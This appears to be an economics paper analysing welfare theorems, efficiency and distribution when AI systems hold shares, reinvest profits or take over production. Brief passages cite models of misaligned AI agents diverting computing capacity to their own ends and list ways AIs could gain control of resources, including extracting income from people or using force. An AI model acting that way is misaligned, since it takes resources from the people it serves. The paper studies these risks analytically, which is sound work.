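If the AI always prefers a little more energy, the equilibrium is Pareto efficient when the AI is counted as a consumer. The proof of the first welfare theorem applies unchanged because people and the AI together own all the shares and the AI's preferences are locally nonsatiated.

Every row of the table is efficient in this sense. In the last row, people could have more food only if the firm had more energy, and that energy would have to come from the AI. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the first row to the last.

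This result requires the AI to have a consistent ranking and to buy the affordable bundle that it ranks highest. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reviewed several experiments in which language models' choices were consistent with the standard economic theory of rational choice, and other work that questioned whether the models' preferences were stable. Those models are now old, and a newer one might do better or worse. Hadfield and Koh also discuss AI systems that shop for people, where purchases are judged by the person's ranking and the person bears the loss from a mistake. When an AI shareholder buys for itself, the standard is its own ranking.

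Suppose an AI owns the whole firm and ranks bundles by energy alone, but because of a quirk in its training it spends half its dividends on food. The firm uses 66.7 units of energy to make 81.6 units of food. The AI gets 33.3 units of energy and 20.4 of food, and people get the other 61.2 of food. Giving the AI's food to people would make them better off and leave the AI as well off by its own ranking. The equilibrium is therefore not Pareto efficient, even though every market clears and the firm maximises its profit.

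### Efficiency given the AI's take

A different result holds even with this quirk. Whatever the AI buys, and for whatever reason, the equilibrium is efficient given what the AI takes, meaning that no feasible change can help one person without harming another while the AI keeps exactly what it has.

To prove this, let x_a be the AI's bundle and m_a its dividends. Suppose a feasible alternative leaves the AI with x_a, leaves every person at least as well off, and makes at least one person better off. We again use the equilibrium prices.

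1. People's new bundles together cost more than people's income. This follows from people's own choices and local nonsatiation, as in the original proof.
2. The AI's bundle has not changed. It costs exactly m_a, because the AI spends all its income.
3. All the bundles together therefore cost more than people's income plus m_a. Since the shares sum to one, that total equals the value of the endowments plus all the profits.
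4. No other production plans would earn more at these prices. The alternative thus calls for goods worth more than the endowments and its own output, so it is not feasible.

These steps do not use the AI's ranking, so the AI need not have one and could choose its purchases by rolling dice. The result also does not depend on whether the AI counts, because the comparison holds its bundle fixed in either case. The proof assumes only that the AI spends all its income, which is used in step 2. If it left 10 unspent, people's new bundles could cost up to 10 more than their income without any contradiction.

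We can also treat the AI's goods as missing from the start. In the last row of the table, people get 70.7 units of food, which is the most that a population starting with 50 units of energy could make (10√50). The same reasoning applies to the AI that buys food by mistake. After it takes its energy, the remaining 66.7 units yield 81.6 units of food. The AI takes 20.4 of these, which leaves 61.2 for people.

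*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) uses the same step to restate the first welfare theorem for economies with advanced AI. The paper assigns each AI system a status before trade begins. Systems classed as "agents" or "welfare subjects" count in the definition of efficiency. A "tool" does not count, and the theorem assumes that its allocation is the same in every feasible alternative, so the tools' goods cancel out of the sums, as x_a does above.

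That assumption is reasonable for a machine that needs a fixed amount of fuel to do its job, but less so for a shareholder, because nothing physical stops people from using the energy that an AI has bought. If we call the AI's bundle fixed, we rule out by definition the changes that would help people most. Perrier acknowledges that an allocation that is efficient under one assignment of statuses may not be under another.

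### Efficiency for people alone

The equilibrium is efficient for people alone if no feasible change, including one that takes goods from the AI, would help one person without harming another person, regardless of the effect on the AI. The equilibrium fails this test whenever the AI's bundle contains anything people could use, either directly or as an input to something they want.

The proof is to transfer what the AI holds to people who want it. If the AI holds a good that some person would like more of, that person can have it. If it holds an input, a firm that can use the input can make extra output for somebody who wants it. No other person's bundle changes. In the last row of the table, moving the AI's 50 units of energy to the firm raises people's food from 70.7 units to 100.

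The welfare theorem does not rule this out, because people's income does not include the AI's dividends. A hundred units of food would cost 141 at the equilibrium price. That is more than people's income of 100 but less than 150, the combined value of the endowment and the profit.

The condition that people could use the AI's goods excludes some cases. Suppose each unit of food leaves behind one unit of husks, which people cannot use and the AI wants. If the firm uses all the energy, it makes 100 units of each and its profit is 100. The AI spends its dividends of 100θ on the 100 units of husks, so husks cost θ each. The firm needs to take in 2 for each unit of food and its husks together, so the price of food is 2 − θ. People have an income of 200 − 100θ, which buys exactly 100 units of food whatever θ is. Even if the AI owned the whole firm, people would still get all the food, because all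 the AI's dividends would go toward making it cheaper, and the equilibrium would be efficient for people alone.

A positive price therefore doesn't by itself show that people could use what the AI buys. That depends on what else they could do with it, or with the resources that went into it. If the firm had to use extra energy to make the husks, the AI's purchases would again mean less food.

### Why the AI's tastes matter to people

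When one AI owns the whole firm, people have 100 units of energy to sell, regardless of which good the AI wants. But they get 100 units of food if it wants husks, 70.7 if it wants energy and 50 if it wants food. Residents also got 50 units when foreigners owned the firm.

The difference comes from prices. People in the small economy sell energy and buy food. An AI that buys food competes with them, while an AI that buys energy competes with the firm for what they sell, so each unit of energy buys more food. The price of food falls from 2 to 1.41, and people's energy buys 70.7 units instead of 50. Their gain comes out of the AI's dividends, because more expensive energy cuts the firm's profit from 100 units of energy to 50.

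This effect is negligible for small shareholdings, because only large purchases move the price enough to matter. An AI with 1% of the shares leaves people with about 99.50 units of food whether it wants energy or food. When the firm is using nearly all the energy, one more unit of energy yields half a unit of food, which is also its market price.

Some people may even gain. When one person owned all the energy and another owned the firm, each ate 50 units of food. If an AI that wants energy takes the second person's place, the energy owner eats 70.7 units and the former shareholder eats nothing, unless the AI paid for the shares. The energy owner gains 20.7 units and the former shareholder loses 50, so people as a group lose 29.3. The rise in the price of energy that benefits its owner would hurt someone who owned none but needed it for heating.

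Real people mostly sell labour, and the direction in which an AI's demands would move wages is harder to predict. In Pinter's model, labour and useful computing are complements: each makes the other more productive. AI agents that divert computing capacity leave less of it for production, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. An AI shareholder that bought computing capacity for its own use could have the same effect. If it bought people's labour directly, wages would tend to rise.

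### The weights implied by an equilibrium

The change of owner can also be described as a change in how much the market favours each consumer. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities,

Σ_i α_i U_i(x_i),

subject to the available resources and technology. The result assumes that each utility function is continuous, increasing and concave. The weight α_i is inversely proportional to consumer i's marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility that one more unit of income would bring. If extra income matters less to a consumer the richer they are, then greater wealth means a greater weight.

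Negishi used this to give a new proof that an equilibrium exists. He starts with any set of weights, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, and calculates what each consumer's bundle costs at the corresponding prices. He then raises the weights of consumers whose income exceeds the cost of their bundle and lowers the weights of those whose income falls short. By a fixed-point theorem, some set of weights needs no adjustment. At those weights every budget balances, so the allocation is an equilibrium.

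In the small economy, let people's utility be the amount of food they eat and the AI's utility be the amount of energy it gets. Give food a weight of α and the AI's energy a weight of 1. The weighted sum is

10α√z + (100 − z).

It is highest when 5α/√z = 1, so α = √z/5. This is also the price of food, so the price column in the table also gives the weights. The weight on food falls from 2 when people own the whole firm to 1.41 when the AI does. (With no AI shareholder, any weight of 2 or more would give the same allocation, since all the energy already goes into food.) Neither number means much alone, because each depends on the scales we choose for the two utilities. But if those scales stay fixed, the fall shows that the equilibrium puts more weight on the AI's energy relative to people's food.

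An equilibrium always does best by its own weights, because those weights come from the purchasing power that produced it. Moving from the allocation where people own everything to the one where the AI owns the firm lowers the score from 200 to 191 if the weight on food is 2, but raises it from 141 to 150 if the weight is 1.41. The weights therefore shouldn't be read as a judgment about what ought to happen.

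The same problem arises in climate economics, where Stanton criticises models that use Negishi weights because the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions of the world. Without these weights, models that maximise global welfare would recommend equalising incomes as part of their advice on climate policy. Judging an economy with AI shareholders by its equilibrium weights would likewise take the AI's wealth for granted.

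### Is this only a question of distribution?

An economist might object that none of this is about efficiency. Suppose a rich person owned the whole firm and spent all the dividends on 50 units of energy to heat a swimming pool. Everyone else would again get 70.7 units of food. Most economists would call that a matter of distribution, which the first welfare theorem does not address.

The objection is correct about Pareto efficiency, provided that the AI counts. Pareto efficiency does not test fairness. *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient if nothing could make the dictator better off and no slave could gain without someone else losing. An AI that buys half of the energy at market prices is a mild case by comparison. Anyone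 who dislikes the outcome can propose to move shares or income from the AI to people, just as they might propose to tax the owner of the pool.

The comparison with the pool fails if the AI does not count. Economists call a payment a transfer when one party gains what the other loses. The swimmer's pleasure is a gain that can be weighed against other people's smaller meals. If the AI does not count, there is no gain to weigh against the 29.3 units of food that people lose, and the loss is the same as if a fire had destroyed 50 units of energy. Whether an AI should count is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle, but the answer determines whether the AI's spending is a transfer or a loss.

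Some models of advanced AI already treat AI's use of resources as a loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the capital stock K grows according to

K̇ = Y − C − X − δK,

where Y is output, C is human consumption, X is what AI systems extract and δK is the wear on existing capital. Extraction has the same place in this equation as depreciation: whatever goes to it is no longer available for people's consumption or for new investment. The paper describes X as a leak and an externality, while an AI shareholder pays the market price for everything it takes. That difference matters for law and for incentives, but it does not put any of the resources back within people's reach.

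In Pinter's one-sector economy, investors ignore the risk that their AI agents impose on everyone else, so under stated conditions a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off. The economy with an AI shareholder has no such externality. Its equilibrium is efficient given what the AI gets, so no rule about how firms produce or how people trade can help one person without harming another, unless the rule changes what the AI gets.

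## A shareholder that never spends its profits

An owner that buys nothing seems to compete less with people for food or energy than one that uses them. A company with no members could be such an owner if its software had instructions to earn as much as possible and none about what to do with the money. But people can get the goods this owner doesn't buy only if they have the income to pay for them.

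### Unsold goods in the small economy

Suppose an AI owns all the shares in the small economy and doesn't spend its profit. As before, energy costs 1 per unit, and if the firm uses z units, it sells its food for 2z and makes a profit of z.

People receive no dividends, so their income is the value of their energy, 100, and they spend all of it on food. The food market therefore clears only if the firm's output is worth 100, so 2z = 100 and z = 50. But people offer all 100 units of energy for sale, and only the firm buys any, so the energy market clears only at z = 100.

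| Energy used by the firm | Price of food | Food made | Food people can afford | Unsold food | Unsold energy | Value of unsold goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 1.73 | 86.6 | 57.7 | 28.9 | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The economy has no competitive equilibrium. Equilibrium allows a surplus of a good whose price is zero, but neither price can be zero here, because the firm would demand unlimited energy if energy were free, and people would demand unlimited food if food were free. Lowering both prices in the same proportion doesn't change the quantities demanded, because people's income and the firm's profit fall in that proportion too.

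The general reason is a piece of accounting called Walras's law. Let d be the list of excess demands, meaning what consumers want to buy minus the endowments and the firms' net output. If every consumer spends all their income, total spending equals the value of the endowments plus all profits, so p·d = 0 at any prices. If some owner leaves an amount S unspent, then

p·d = −S.

Goods worth S remain unsold, as in the last column of the table, where the value of the unsold goods always equals the firm's profit. Arrow and Debreu require p·d = 0 in equilibrium, since only free goods may be in surplus. Any unspent profit, however small, therefore rules out equilibrium. Even if the AI held 1% of the shares and people held the rest, the food market would clear at z = 99.0 and the energy market at z = 100.

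An owner can have limited wants without causing this problem. Arrow and Debreu note that their assumption against satiation need only apply to bundles the economy could provide. For example, an AI that would be content with a million units of energy would still spend all its income in an economy that has only 100.

### Giving the unspent income to others

*Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (Mas-Colell, 1992) mentions two other settings with satiated consumers. Drèze and Müller (1980) studied one where prices are fixed and people trade ration coupons. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied another, where people choose among lotteries for a fixed number of indivisible objects. A person there who is already certain of getting their favourite object has no use for more income.

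Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, proposed revising the definition of equilibrium to share out the unspent income among the traders. Each trader's budget is the market value of their endowment plus a "dividend", which need not come from owning shares. *Equilibrium theory with satiable and non-ordered preferences* credits Mas-Colell with a similar concept, "equilibrium with slack", which is weaker than ordinary competitive equilibrium.

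In the small economy, the AI would give up only the 100 that it would not have spent. That money would go to people, who could then buy all 100 units of food, as they do when they own the firm.

The new definition does not determine who receives the dividends. Suppose one person owns all the energy and another owns nothing. If the second person receives the whole 100, each of them eats 50 units of food. If they share the 100 equally, the energy owner eats 75 units and the other person 25. Both outcomes are efficient. Dreze and Aumann considered their definition too broad because any Pareto efficient allocation has some system of dividends and prices that supports it. They narrowed it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that rewards each participant for their average contribution to the groups they could join. With many small traders, every Shapley value allocation corresponds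 to dividends that are never negative. These dividends depend only on which trades a person can make, not on their tastes, and are higher for people with a wider range of possible trades.

Allouch and Le Van (2008) showed that these dividends are needed only if the economy could provide every bundle that would fully satisfy the consumer. Otherwise an ordinary equilibrium can exist. For example, an AI that was indifferent between all bundles could buy 50 units of energy and let them go to waste, and both markets would clear at z = 50. But this would be inefficient, because the firm could have turned the wasted energy into food. If the AI insisted on owning nothing, even this equilibrium would not exist.

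Allouch and Le Van also point out that raising consumers' incomes through dividends is costly in decentralised markets, if it is possible at all. Somebody has to identify the idle income and pass it on. Lending could partly replace the dividends. If the AI lent people its profit of 100 and never collected the debt, they could buy all the food, just as they could with a dividend. But people who expected to repay the loan would not treat it as income.

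### An owner that reinvests forever

Companies more often put unspent profit back into production. Reinvesting means buying machines, which creates demand and lets markets clear. If the economy has a last date, as in the Arrow–Debreu model, this only delays the problem, because nobody wants new machines on that date and the owner again has income that it will not spend. If there is no last date, the owner can keep reinvesting forever.

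A simple example is an economy with a single good, which people can either eat or use as machines. A stock of k machines produces √k units a year, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. Keeping the stock constant takes 0.1k units a year, which leaves √k − 0.1k to eat.

| Machines k | Yearly output | Needed to replace worn-out machines | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
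| 36 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Steady consumption is highest at 25 machines. If an owner receives and reinvests all output, the stock grows until it reaches 100 machines. Output is then twice as high as with 25 machines, but all of it goes to replacing the ten machines that wear out each year, leaving nothing to consume.

An economy with more than 25 machines is dynamically inefficient, meaning it could raise consumption at some date without lowering it at any other. With 36 machines, people could eat 11 at once and then have 2.5 units a year instead of 2.4. With 100 machines, they could eat 75 at once and then have 2.5 units a year. In 1953 Edmond Malinvaud studied efficient accumulation over an endless future, and in 1961 Edmund Phelps called the stock that gives the highest steady consumption the Golden Rule level. In a growing economy, the stock is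 above that level if the return on capital, after wear, is lower than the growth rate.

An owner that lives forever avoids this mistake if it wants to consume. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, described the best plan for someone who values consumption at every date but discounts later enjoyment at a constant rate. Under this plan, the stock approaches the level at which the net return on one more machine equals the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, this economy would settle at about 11 machines and consumption of 2.2 units a year. A more patient owner would choose a larger stock, but never more than 25 machines.

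How much people eat in the long run also depends on the reinvesting owner's share of output. Suppose the owner receives a fraction s and people eat the rest. The stock settles at 100s² machines, which produce 10s units a year, and people eat 10s(1 − s) of them. They eat 1.6 units if the owner's share is 20%, 2.5 if it is 50%, and 1.6 again if it is 80%. Up to one half, a larger share for the owner leaves people with more to eat in the long run, because the extra machines raise output enough to more than make up for people's smaller share.

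One half is also the share of output that the machines' owner would receive in a competitive market with this technology. The other half would go to the suppliers of other inputs, such as labour or land. An AI that owned only the machines and reinvested all the income from them would therefore bring the economy to the Golden Rule level, if people spent all their wages on consumption. To go beyond that level, the AI would need other income, such as land rents, pure profit or payment for its own work.

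### Why the proof can fail when there is no last date

The AI that reinvests everything violates the first welfare theorem's assumption that every consumer's preferences are locally nonsatiated. But dynamic inefficiency can also arise when all the owners are ordinary people who spend everything they earn before they die. Peter Diamond showed this in 1965 with a model in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. If they have no better way to save, they may keep building up capital even when its return is lower than the economy's growth rate.

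The proof of the theorem requires the total value of everything in the economy to be finite, which may not hold over an endless future. With 100 machines, one more machine adds 0.05 to yearly output but loses 0.1 to wear, so the net return is −5%. At prices that reflect this return, a unit of food for delivery next year costs 1.05 units today, and a unit for delivery in fifty years costs about 13. The value of all future output is therefore infinite. No alternative can cost more than an infinite amount, so the contradiction needed for the proof does not arise.

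In an economy where each generation is 3% larger than the last and savings earn only 1% over a working life, a transfer of one unit from each young person provides 1.03 units for each old person. Everyone who gives up a unit when young then gets 1.03 back in old age, compared with 1.01 from saving it. The first old generation gains without having contributed, and every later generation is repaid because another always follows. If the world had a known end, the last young generation would lose. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) proves that a small enough transfer of this kind, begun late enough, makes some people better off and nobody worse off whenever the return is below growth.

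David Cass found a general criterion in 1972. Let R be one plus the return and G be one plus the growth rate. For an economy that grows steadily, the criterion is that the sum

1 + R/G + (R/G)² + (R/G)³ + …

must be infinite for the path to be efficient, which is the case exactly when R is at least as large as G. With 100 machines and no growth, R/G is 0.95 and the sum is 20, so the path is inefficient. With 25 machines, the net return is zero and every term is 1. The sum is infinite and the path is efficient, even though the value of future output is infinite there too.

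Land makes dynamic inefficiency less likely. If the return on savings stayed below the growth rate, a field whose rent grew with the economy would have infinite value. Savers therefore bid up the price of land instead of building too many machines. An AI that wanted only to accumulate might do the same, and the people who sold it their land could spend the money. Taxes weaken this protection. In *MPK < g*, İmrohoroğlu (2023) calibrated a model to the US economy and found that a 6.18% tax on land sales was enough to produce dynamic inefficiency. In the model, a state pension paid for by current workers raises welfare, and the best one replaces 70% of a worker's average lifetime earnings, compared with an actual US rate of about 56%.

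### Do firms pay out more than they absorb?

Real economies have many rates of return, and it is not obvious which one to compare with growth. In *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989) noted that US Treasury bills earned an average of 0.3% a year after inflation between 1926 and 1986, well below economic growth. Accounting profits, however, suggested a return on capital of about 10%. Only the Treasury bill figure suggests that the economy had too much capital. They showed that an economy can be efficient even if its safe interest rate is permanently negative, because people accept a low return to avoid the risk that the price of capital will fall.

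Their own test compares the income that capital earns with the amount that firms invest. The economy is dynamically efficient if capital income exceeds investment by at least some fixed fraction of the capital stock's market value, at all times and whatever happens. It is inefficient if investment always exceeds capital income by such a margin. They describe the question as whether the capital sector is "on net a spout or a sink". In the machine economy, 16 machines earn 2 units a year and need 1.6 for replacement, which leaves 0.4. With 36 machines, earnings are 3 units and replacement takes 3.6, so people must make up the missing 0.6 from their other income.

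Between 1929 and 1985, US capital income exceeded investment by more than 8% of gross national product every year. The test also pointed to efficiency in England, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan between 1960 and 1984. In 1984 Japan invested 28% of its national product, compared with 18% in the United States, but its capital income was also higher, at 38% compared with 28%.

Data from those years cannot settle the matter because the test covers the whole future. Abel and colleagues acknowledged this, citing Phelps's remark that nobody can judge a path "prior to eternity". In *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul argue that the 1989 study made strong implicit assumptions about the future. Using a different test, they also found that the United States does not accumulate too much capital, but they stress that efficient accumulation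 is not the same as Pareto efficiency.

Capital income is also difficult to measure. It should include only the return on things produced by investment, so it should exclude land rent and pure profit. It should also exclude the earnings of self-employed doctors and lawyers, which are mostly pay for work. Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, used newer data to correct the figures for land and self-employment. The 1989 study had put American land rents at about 5% of national product and had no separate figures for other countries. Geerolf estimated that Japan's land rents were about 17% of its national product.

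After these corrections, no advanced economy passed the test for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea met the condition for inefficiency. South Korea may have been catching up with richer countries, however, and high investment is normal during that process. The test was inconclusive for the other countries, which fell between the two conditions. The result for the United States is sensitive to small errors: it would count as inefficient if its capital income had been overestimated by 3% of GDP. In an unfinished draft, Geerolf (2019) went further and argued that the return on additional capital is far below the growth rate everywhere.

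The correction for pure profit would matter even more in an economy whose owner reinvested everything. With 100 machines, an AI that received the whole output would report income and investment of 10 each. The machines would earn only 5 of that income, and the rest would come from land, pure profit or the AI's own work. The AI's firms would seem to break even, although production would absorb twice what the machines earned.

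Research on today's AI boom has mostly concerned kinds of overinvestment other than dynamic inefficiency. *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that overinvest because they are competing for a few dominant positions. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and around three times where demand is less elastic. Such a race could end in a bust, whereas dynamic inefficiency can last forever and doesn't require rivalry. A cash shortfall in the AI industry also wouldn't show that the whole economy has too much capital, since a young industry may absorb money for years before it pays any out.

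Pinter also extends the model of misaligned AI agents to many periods, where people save to build up a stock of AI capacity. In one simulation, a loss of 20% of income reduces the next period's capacity by 20%. Useful AI services become scarcer, so the agents divert less capacity to their own ends, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. Pinter leaves open whether private investment in AI is excessive over time, because answering that question needs a separate welfare analysis. Better AI could move an economy away from dynamic inefficiency. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), better AI raises the return on capital, while additional saving lowers it towards the growth rate.

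### Von Neumann's economy without consumers

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann describes an economy in which workers receive only the necessities of life and all other income is reinvested in production. The model counts these necessities as inputs to production, much like fuel for a machine. It also assumes constant returns to scale and unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources.

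Running process i at unit intensity uses up a_ij units of good j and yields b_ij units one period later. The unknowns are the intensity x_i of each process, the price y_j of each good, the factor α by which the economy grows each period, and the interest factor β, which is one plus the interest rate. They must satisfy two sets of conditions:

α Σ_i a_ij x_i ≤ Σ_i b_ij x_i for every good j, and

β Σ_j a_ij y_j ≥ Σ_j b_ij y_j for every process i.

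The first set requires the economy to produce enough of each good to grow by the factor α. Any good it produces in excess has a price of zero. The second requires that no process earn more than the interest on its inputs, and a process that earns less goes unused. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that α and β are equal, and that every solution has the same value of α. That value is also the fastest growth the technology allows for all goods together.

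For example, suppose an automatic farm turns one machine into 1.21 units of food, and a factory turns one unit of food, eaten by its workers, into one machine. An economy with 100 machines and 110 units of food will have 110 machines and 121 units of food a year later, so it grows by 10%. If a unit of food costs 1, a machine costs 1.1. The factory turns food worth 1 into a machine worth 1.1, and the farm turns a machine worth 1.1 into food worth 1.21, so both earn the interest rate of 10%. A second factory that needed 1.05 units of food per machine would earn less than 5%, so nobody would use it.

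If owners eat some of their profit, growth slows. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, the growth rate equals the interest rate times the fraction of profit that owners save. Suppose the owners in the example eat half of their profit. To grow steadily, the economy now needs to start with 100 machines and 105 units of food. After a year it has 105 machines and 121 units of food. The owners eat 10.75 units, and the remaining 110.25 are 5% more than the year before. A tax that took half of the profit and fed people with it would slow growth by the same amount.

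Von Neumann concluded that prices bring about "the technically most efficient intensities of production". This is production efficiency, meaning the economy cannot produce more of one good without producing less of another or using more inputs. Koopmans gives the corresponding conditions on prices in the simplest linear case: no process makes a profit, every process in use breaks even, no good has a negative price, and any good that is not fully used is free. None of these conditions involves consumers. Koopmans called the theory behind them "pre-institutional" because it applies equally to perfect competition and perfect central planning.

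Production efficiency is therefore a much weaker property than Pareto efficiency. In the small economy, the owner left its profit unspent and the firm used all 100 units of energy. Production was efficient because no plan could have yielded more food, but people could afford only half of the food and the rest went unsold.

### Accumulation as a want

One reply is that an owner that reinvests forever wants more machines, so it is spending its profits on machines for its own use. If the owner counts, the economy with 100 machines is then Pareto efficient, because letting people consume 75 of the machines would make the owner worse off, but the economy is still inefficient if only people count.

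The same reply applies to the small economy. An AI that stockpiled energy for its own sake would have the same effect as one that buys energy to use, and people would again eat 70.7 units of food. They could also afford that amount at z = 50 when the AI left its profit unspent, but in that case the other 50 units of energy went unsold.

An outsider cannot tell from an owner's accounts whether it values machines or merely follows a rule to reinvest. The accounts may even look the same for an owner that will never spend and one that is saving for a single large purchase. An AI that wanted as many goods as possible on one distant date would also build up the stock to nearly 100 machines and take nothing out until then.

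## How an AI comes to own profits, and whether people lose by it

Each case so far has depended on who receives the firm's profit, but many economists would expect competition to remove that profit. If a firm earns more than its inputs cost, newcomers copy it until the price of food falls enough to eliminate the profit. Shares would then be worth nothing, whoever held them.

### Profit as the rent of a scarce input

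Whether this happens depends on what the newcomers have to copy. Suppose that making food takes plants as well as energy, and that k plants and z units of energy make 10√(zk) units of food, so returns to scale are constant. Suppose also that anyone can build a plant with 25 units of energy, and that a plant lasts for one round of production. People have 100 units of energy, and they get the most food by using 50 to build two plants and 50 to run them. This yields 10√(50 × 2) = 100 units of food, while one plant or three would yield only 86.6. Competing firms also end up with two plants. Food sells for 1 per unit, and the revenue of 100 just covers the energy and the plants, leaving no profit. People therefore eat all the food, whoever owns the firms.

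If there is only one plant and nobody can build another, then k = 1 and the formula is 10√z again. Firms that want to make food have to rent the plant, and they bid up the rent until it equals what the plant contributes. At the margin a plant adds 5√z units of food. At the old price of √z/5 these are worth z, so the rent is z, which was the old profit. When z = 100, the firm takes in 200, pays 100 for energy and 100 in rent, and makes no profit. Prices and meals are the same as before. An AI that owned the plant and wanted energy would leave people with 70.7 units of food, as it did when it owned all the shares.

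Lionel McKenzie built a general equilibrium model with constant returns in 1954, the year of Arrow and Debreu's paper. Arrow compared the two models in 1971. In the Arrow-Debreu model, pure profit goes to owners who need not supply capital or management. In McKenzie's, firms make no pure profit, and the equivalent income is a payment for entrepreneurial resources. Pignol (1998) notes in *Returns to Scale and the Nullity of Profits in Competitive Equilibrium* that general equilibrium theory gets positive profits by fixing the number of firms in advance, so newcomers cannot compete them away.

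With constant returns, we can therefore ask who owns the inputs that nobody can reproduce, instead of who owns the firms. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied a technology that makes machines a perfect substitute for workers. Korinek (2018) reports in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* that workers do not necessarily lose if machines can multiply without limit, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. But if production also needs an input that can't be reproduced, such as land, the owners of that input eventually get all the gains and workers are worse off.

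Competition can also fail because software is expensive to write and almost free to copy. Korinek and Ding Xuan Ng find that such technologies create natural monopolies, whose profits persist. These firms do not take prices as given, so the welfare theorem would not apply even if people owned every share.

### Who gets the profit if nobody owns the technique

Ellerman (2020), in *How Mathematics Obscures Conceptual Errors in Arrow-Debreu General Equilibrium Model*, argues that Arrow and Debreu misunderstood what shareholders own. Shareholders own a company, and the company owns things such as machines. Nobody can own a "production set", the list of possible plans that Arrow and Debreu's model assigns to each firm. The product belongs to whoever owned the inputs, and contracts determine who that is. A company can hire workers, workers can rent the company's machines, or an outsider can hire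 both. The profit goes to a different party in each case, even if the company's shareholders are the same.

Chrysler bought the twelve American plants of the Briggs Manufacturing Company in 1953 and leased one of them, in Detroit, to the carmaker Packard. Chrysler owned the factory, but Packard ran it and owned the car bodies made there.

Ellerman concludes that no competitive equilibrium can include pure profit. Suppose somebody buys all the energy in the small economy for 100, sells the food for 200 and keeps the difference. If anyone can use the same technique, a rival could offer the energy sellers 110 and still keep 90, and another could outbid the rival. In a market without frictions, the bidding continues as long as any profit remains.

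The usual defence is that the profit is income from a private factor that nobody can buy. Ellerman replies that Arrow and Debreu never identified an input that is privately owned but impossible to sell or rent. In 1971 Arrow and Frank Hahn assumed only that some inputs are not in fact sold. But whether an owner sells an input or keeps it depends on prices, which the model is supposed to explain. Hahn later reconsidered, and wrote in 1988 that Nicholas Kaldor was "substantially right" to insist that perfectly competitive equilibrium makes sense only with constant returns.

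The critique is persuasive, but it changes little in the small economy. Once the scarce plant has its own market, its owner gets 100 no matter who runs it. The welfare theorem also still holds, because its proof covers the case where every firm's profit is zero and all income comes from endowments.

If Ellerman's argument is right, an AI could take over production without owning any shares. It would need only the legal power to make contracts and suppliers willing to wait for their money. An AI with no property could rent the plant for 100, buy the energy for 100 and sell the food for 200. It would control the whole food industry and own everything the industry made, but it would make no profit, because competition for the plant and the energy would absorb all the revenue.

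An AI with a better technique could keep some of what it produces. Suppose it can make 110 units of food from inputs that people could turn into only 100. It could pay people 100 units for the plant and the energy and keep 10 for itself. The scarce input here is the AI's know-how. If a second AI had the same technique, the two would bid against each other for the plant and the energy, and people would get nearly all 110 units.

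Ellerman thinks that owning a company looks like owning its profit because real markets have frictions. To take the profit, a challenger would have to persuade all of the company's suppliers to sign new contracts, and buying the company is often cheaper. An AI that could negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once might find it cheaper to replace the contracts. Profits could then move to the AI without any shares changing hands.

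### Shares bought and shares given

When an AI does acquire shares, the effect on people depends on what it pays for them. Suppose an AI that wants energy arrives with 50 units of its own and uses them to buy half of the firm. The firm uses 100 units of energy and makes a profit of 100, so half of it is worth 50, and the AI has paid the full value. People now have 150 units of energy to sell and receive 50 in dividends. Their income of 200 buys 100 units of food at a price of 2, exactly what they had before the AI came. The AI spends its own dividends on 50 units of energy and is back where it started. (A real buyer would have some reason to trade, such as wanting its energy later.)

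If people give the AI half of the firm, they eat only 81.6 units of food, whether the AI arrives with nothing or with 50 units of energy that it keeps. If it pays only 20 units of energy for the half, people eat 89.4. The final shareholdings are the same in every case, so we can't tell from a list of a firm's owners alone whether people have lost anything.

Korinek lists several ways AI systems could gain control of resources. Within property rights, they could receive an initial endowment, or accumulate wealth because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside property rights, they could use superior intelligence to extract income from people, or use force. An AI that earns its money and buys shares at their full value resembles the AI that paid 50, while a grant of shares from a government or an inventor resembles the gift.

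Whether people lose also depends on where the AI got its energy. If people could never have used the source, they have lost nothing. But if they would otherwise have found and used those 50 units, they would have had 150 units and could have made 122.5 units of food. An AI that claims unowned resources may therefore impose a loss on people even if it pays full price for everything it later buys.

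### Why trade with AI systems does not make people poorer as a group

If people keep everything they had, the arrival of AI traders cannot make them worse off as a group. Economists use the same argument to show that a country can gain from foreign trade. We treat people as a representative household with one ranking of bundles. It owns the endowment ω and all the existing firms. Before the AI traders arrive, the firms' combined production plan is y⁰ and the household consumes x⁰, which can be no more than ω + y⁰. The AI traders then arrive with their own resources and wants, prices change to p, and the firms switch to a plan y.

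1. The household's income is p·ω + p·y, because it still owns the endowment and the firms.
2. The firms could have kept the old plan, and they choose the most profitable one, so p·y ≥ p·y⁰.
3. The household's income is therefore at least p·ω + p·y⁰, which is enough to buy x⁰.
4. The household can still afford its old bundle, so whatever it chooses must be at least as good.

It makes no difference what the AI traders want, how many there are or how capable they are.

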